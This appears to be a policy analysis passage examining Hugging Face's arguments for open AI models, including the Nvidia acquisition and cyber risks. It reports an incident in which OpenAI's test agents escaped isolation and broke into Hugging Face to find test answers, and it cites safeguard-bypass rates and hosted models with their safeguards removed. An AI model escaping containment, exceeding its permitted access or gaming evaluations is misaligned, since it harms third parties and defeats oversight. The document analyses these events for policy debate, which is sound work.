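Delangue told Congress that a few wealthy organisations dominated AI, and that open models let small companies share in the gains. His examples included marble cutters who used AI to identify materials and print shops that generated images for T-shirts. Hugging Face's comments to the NTIA cited a study that valued open-source software at $8.8 trillion on the demand side and just over $4 billion on the supply side. Hugging Face concluded that investment in open technology pays off more than a thousandfold. Hugging Face (2025) raised the multiplier to about 2,000 in its response to the US government's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan.

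Writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost roughly $4 billion. If the software didn't exist and each company had to write its own replacement, companies would spend $8.8 trillion. The ratio of the two figures shows how many times companies avoid repeating the same work, so it doesn't mean that another dollar spent on open source would produce $2,000.

The estimate carries over to AI only in part. Without open models, most companies would rent a hosted model rather than pay the very high cost of training their own, so the saving is the difference between that rent and the cost of running an open model. Running a large model also takes costly hardware, whereas most open-source programs run on computers companies already own. Volunteers can read and repair a program line by line, which they can't do with billions of weights. Open models probably create a lot of value,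 partly by forcing hosted providers to keep prices down, but the software study can't show how much.

The company also argued in 2024 that keeping models closed doesn't keep their abilities scarce for long, since an open equivalent had followed every recent prominent closed model. It cited GPT-3, which it dated to 2021, and two open models of 2022, OPT and BLOOM. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in 2020, so the lag was about two years. In its 2025 submission, Hugging Face went further and said open models had caught up. Its main evidence was OlympicCoder, a small model of its own that it said beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding, but a specialised model that wins in its own field hasn't caught up with a general one.

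By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months. Even Delangue said in August that they were behind. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told CNBC he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027. So the 2024 claim has held up fairly well, if "followed" allows for a delay.

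If an open equivalent always follows a closed model within months, a single developer gains only limited time by withholding its weights. This weakens the case of Hugging Face's opponents, but it also creates a problem for the company. Any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model would soon be available for download, and governments would have only those months to prepare.

### American leadership and Chinese models

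In Washington, Delangue called openness "extremely aligned with American values and interests" and argued that the United States led in AI because its researchers had published their work. Representative Ted Lieu asked how the country could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue answered that the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that researchers had published. Lieu said he had no objection to open research and was asking about finished products. Delangue's example didn't settle that question, since OpenAI had used open research to build a closed product.

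The Trump administration was receptive to this argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Hugging Face had called for American leadership in open AI four months earlier, though it was not alone in doing so.

In the year to August 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the Hub, more than any other country's. Delangue blamed American companies for "building in silos" while Chinese ones built on each other's work. Stan calls this explanation convenient for a company that hosts open models, but it matches Delangue's warning in 2023 that American leadership was diminishing as American research became less open.

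The figure is harder to reconcile with the simpler claim that openness serves American interests. Openness seems to serve whoever publishes or downloads good models. An American start-up benefits from building on a free Chinese model, while the American companies that hoped to sell it a model lose a customer. Downloads also don't measure revenue or quality, and one automated system can account for thousands of them. Still, a government that wants other countries to build on American AI has reason to worry about the 41% figure, and publishing more American models is a plausible response. Whether to publish the most capable ones depends on the risks, which download figures don't measure.

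### Who gains from the argument

In its 2025 comments on the EU code, Hugging Face discounted research on loss of control partly because much of it came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful. The same standard applies to Hugging Face, which profits when developers publish models. At the 2023 hearing, Delangue sat beside Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, which had invested in Hugging Face. Farshchi warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were entrenching their dominance. He told the committee that Hugging Face was one of his firm's companies, so its members could take this into account.

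The question became more pressing when Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run them need hardware. When he announced the deal, Huang promised that Hugging Face would support models from every developer, work with competing chips and cloud services, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. He also said that Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models.

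Nvidia could keep all these promises and still favour itself. It could, for example, make its own chips the default or ensure that new models run well on them first. Developers could move their models elsewhere, since the weights are only files, but the Hub is useful largely because everyone else uses it. Delangue had told Congress that openness would counterbalance big companies, and the sale would give one of the biggest control of the main platform for open models.

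The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). 鲍's Chinese summary of the Reuters story, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that officials are also examining Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so its conduct there may be the best available test of its promises about the Hub. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. At the end of October 2026 the deal was pending, and Nvidia expected to complete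 it in the first half of 2027.

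## Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company used an open-weight model to work out what they had done. Delangue has since told the UN Security Council that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. The case is good evidence that a defender can need an open model, but it provides very little evidence about how much such models help attackers.

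### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself) ran the whole attack. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Staff found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. They didn't know whose agents these were or which model powered them.

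Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and calls the incident a "warning shot" because no human had directed the dangerous actions. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would accept, so the break-in did not improve their results.

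*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline of the intrusion lists about 17,600 actions over five days. An alarm system that uses a language model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct it, staff first sent the logs to hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company.

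GLM-5.2's known contribution was this forensic work. Hugging Face didn't say which model had raised the alarm, and much of the remaining defence was ordinary security work, such as fixing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. (The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend.)

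### From a spare model to the Security Council

Hugging Face's first conclusion was that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Delangue soon met OpenAI's executives and called for "radical transparency", including the release of the attack's details and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 23 September he spoke by video to the Security Council, at a meeting France had convened. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. He meant that attackers can have better AI than defenders,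 and that a handful of companies and countries are far ahead of all the others.

He also asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and for disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are complete records of what the agents did. The July case supports this well. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI has since published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. Full traces would let many more people check such accounts, though somebody would first have to remove stolen credentials and usable attack code. Closed developers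 can also disclose incidents and publish their agents' traces, so none of this requires open weights.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted governments to license the most advanced AI systems. He told the same meeting that agents from leading companies had violated their instructions and that "the dangers are real and imminent". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

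Delangue worried that a few people would have much better AI than everyone else, a danger that spreading it more evenly would reduce. Bengio worried that developers can't reliably control their agents. If he is right, spreading the same models gives more people the chance to lose control of them. The July intrusion fits Bengio's worry better, because no malicious person was using an advantage over Hugging Face. A licence could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents' reasoning during the test, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But a licence that only large companies can afford would worsen the concentration of power that Delangue fears.

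### Would vetted access have been enough?

The hosted models failed Hugging Face because their safeguards screened requests by their content. A provider can also offer vetted access, where it checks who a defender is and then relaxes the safeguards for them. OpenAI had such a programme, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June OpenAI had also made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. So a hosted model that could have read the logs probably existed three weeks before Hugging Face needed one.

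Anthropic's experience suggests that vetted access can help defenders on a large scale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw gives the software's makers a chance to fix it before attackers find it too.

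Vetted access still has problems that a local model avoids. A defender has to get approval before the emergency, and the provider decides who qualifies. If even Hugging Face, which handles models for millions of people, wasn't in OpenAI's programme in July, a small hospital is unlikely to have been. The defender also has to send its logs to the provider. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI, it would have given evidence, including its own credentials, to the company whose agents had attacked it, and neither company would have known.

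Many organisations lack the hardware and staff to run a large local model. A sensible defender would want both local and hosted models. The case shows that one well-equipped company needed an open model under the access rules of July 2026, though better rules might have reduced that need.

The attacker was a closed developer's system. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes an American model hacking an American company while a Chinese open model helped the defence. Keeping the attacking model's weights private didn't prevent the attack, but this doesn't show that publishing them would have been safer. OpenAI could deactivate the research model, encrypt it and restrict who could use it, which nobody can do to a model with copies all over the world. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public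 ChatGPT product could cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold, but people who run downloaded weights decide whether to use such protections.

### What attackers gain

Delangue's argument is strongest when safeguards stop honest people more than criminals. A security team obeys a provider's terms, while a criminal looks for a way around them or buys access from somebody else. If criminals nearly always succeed, the safeguards mainly hold back defenders, and open models put the two sides on equal terms. The argument therefore depends on how well safeguards on hosted models work and how much attackers gain from downloaded weights.

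Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, provides some evidence. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, and in August 2026 considered it so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this very short staged release with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable models for this kind of work.

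Anthropic then tested whether GLM-5.3 could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) for known flaws in web browsers. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If each attempt at a flaw had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower, because the model may be unable to exploit some flaws however often it tries. Since the flaws were known, people who install updates promptly also have some protection. Even so, 12% is a worrying success rate because an attacker can automate and repeat the attempts.

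In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This suggests good safeguards stop some attackers, which weakens Delangue's argument. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

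Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so its findings need the same caution as Hugging Face's. A separate assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, supports Anthropic's findings on capability. It ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the previous version's safeguards and security as mixed.

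Mythos Preview, a closed model of similar ability, had existed for months, but Anthropic had kept it from the general public. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 therefore came from giving attackers access to this level of ability.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair challenge to predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker's model even with 17,000 logged events and its own AI specialists.

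Later evidence is less reassuring. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said the attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking frameworks, which security teams had built to test their own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". AI also made the attackers faster and more persistent, but the NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

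Attackers use open models, but they also use closed ones through resold access, and the NCSC didn't estimate how much each contributes. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's release, but the frameworks were spreading too, so the timing proves little. A ban on open weights would not have stopped one case from November, which involved a closed model. The security firm JFrog found an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that was publishing password-stealing files on Hugging Face, disguised as a language model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

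Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from having the same model, either. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. If a hospital's defensive agent crashes a server, the hospital may have to cancel operations, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes the same server loses very little.

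Defenders may do better when they have the stronger model. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). Publishing the strongest models immediately would remove that advantage.

The advantage doesn't last long. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In June, Uren (2026) had already interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK and three allies to mean that nobody could limit these abilities to well-meaning users any longer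 (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). That seems right over a year or two, but the 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that a delay of a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use it.

As of late 2026, the evidence leans towards attackers gaining more from AI than defenders in the short term. How much of that gain comes from open models is unknown. The July intrusion can't resolve this because no attacker used an open model.

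### What the platform can stop

Hugging Face's "ethical openness" relies partly on warnings, gating and removal after a model is public. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the Hub held more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The security company ThreatDown counted 822 new models of this kind in April 2026, up from 75 in July 2025.

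*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. It also found that people widely used the models to produce harmful material, including malicious code, though much of this material was erotic role-play. Download counts don't measure how many users were criminals.

Supporters of these models argue that removing safeguards doesn't by itself make a model a weapon. The developer of one tool that removes them told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, he says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that such models help professionals investigate flaws. Hugging Face's July incident makes this easy to believe, since the company needed a model that would read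 attack commands without refusing. But neither the company nor Delangue described using a version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need one.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, because nobody controls such a model after release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like developers to study ways of customising models without removing every safeguard.

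Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is designed for. This is a reasonable way to protect research, but it is hard to apply. In early October the company removed a model that its maker had openly advertised for offensive hacking. It left up other models from the same maker, including one that users could get by accepting conditions, as well as models that other people advertised for attacks. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. If the advertising makes the difference, a maker can keep the same weights online by writing a less explicit description. Requiring users to accept conditions may deter a cautious company, but a criminal can agree to them and get the model anyway.

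The record on sexual deepfakes is similar. In 2025 the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making them, and Hugging Face removed some but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer that the Hub was hosting tools for generating fake nude images of a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. These models breach the company's rules much more clearly than a general model without safeguards does, so uncertainty about research is a poor excuse for leaving them up.

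When the password-stealing files appeared in November, the company disabled all 13 repositories (the folders where users publish models) the same day, although one had triggered no automatic warning. Malware is an easier case because researchers can run a file to see what it does, and removing the file stops new victims from downloading it.

Removing a model that lacks safeguards achieves less, because people keep their copies and, as Woodward accepts, determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he points out that this is still quite different from offering the result to everyone on a popular website. Taking such models down would make misuse harder for people with little skill, who are probably also the most likely to give up.

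Even that benefit depends on the original model's safeguards. If simple techniques defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time, attackers have little need for altered copies, and deleting them all from the Hub would change little. The developer would have to build in stronger protection before release. Early research suggests that filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data can make a model less able to help build them, according to Michigan Public. Such filtering is harder for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.
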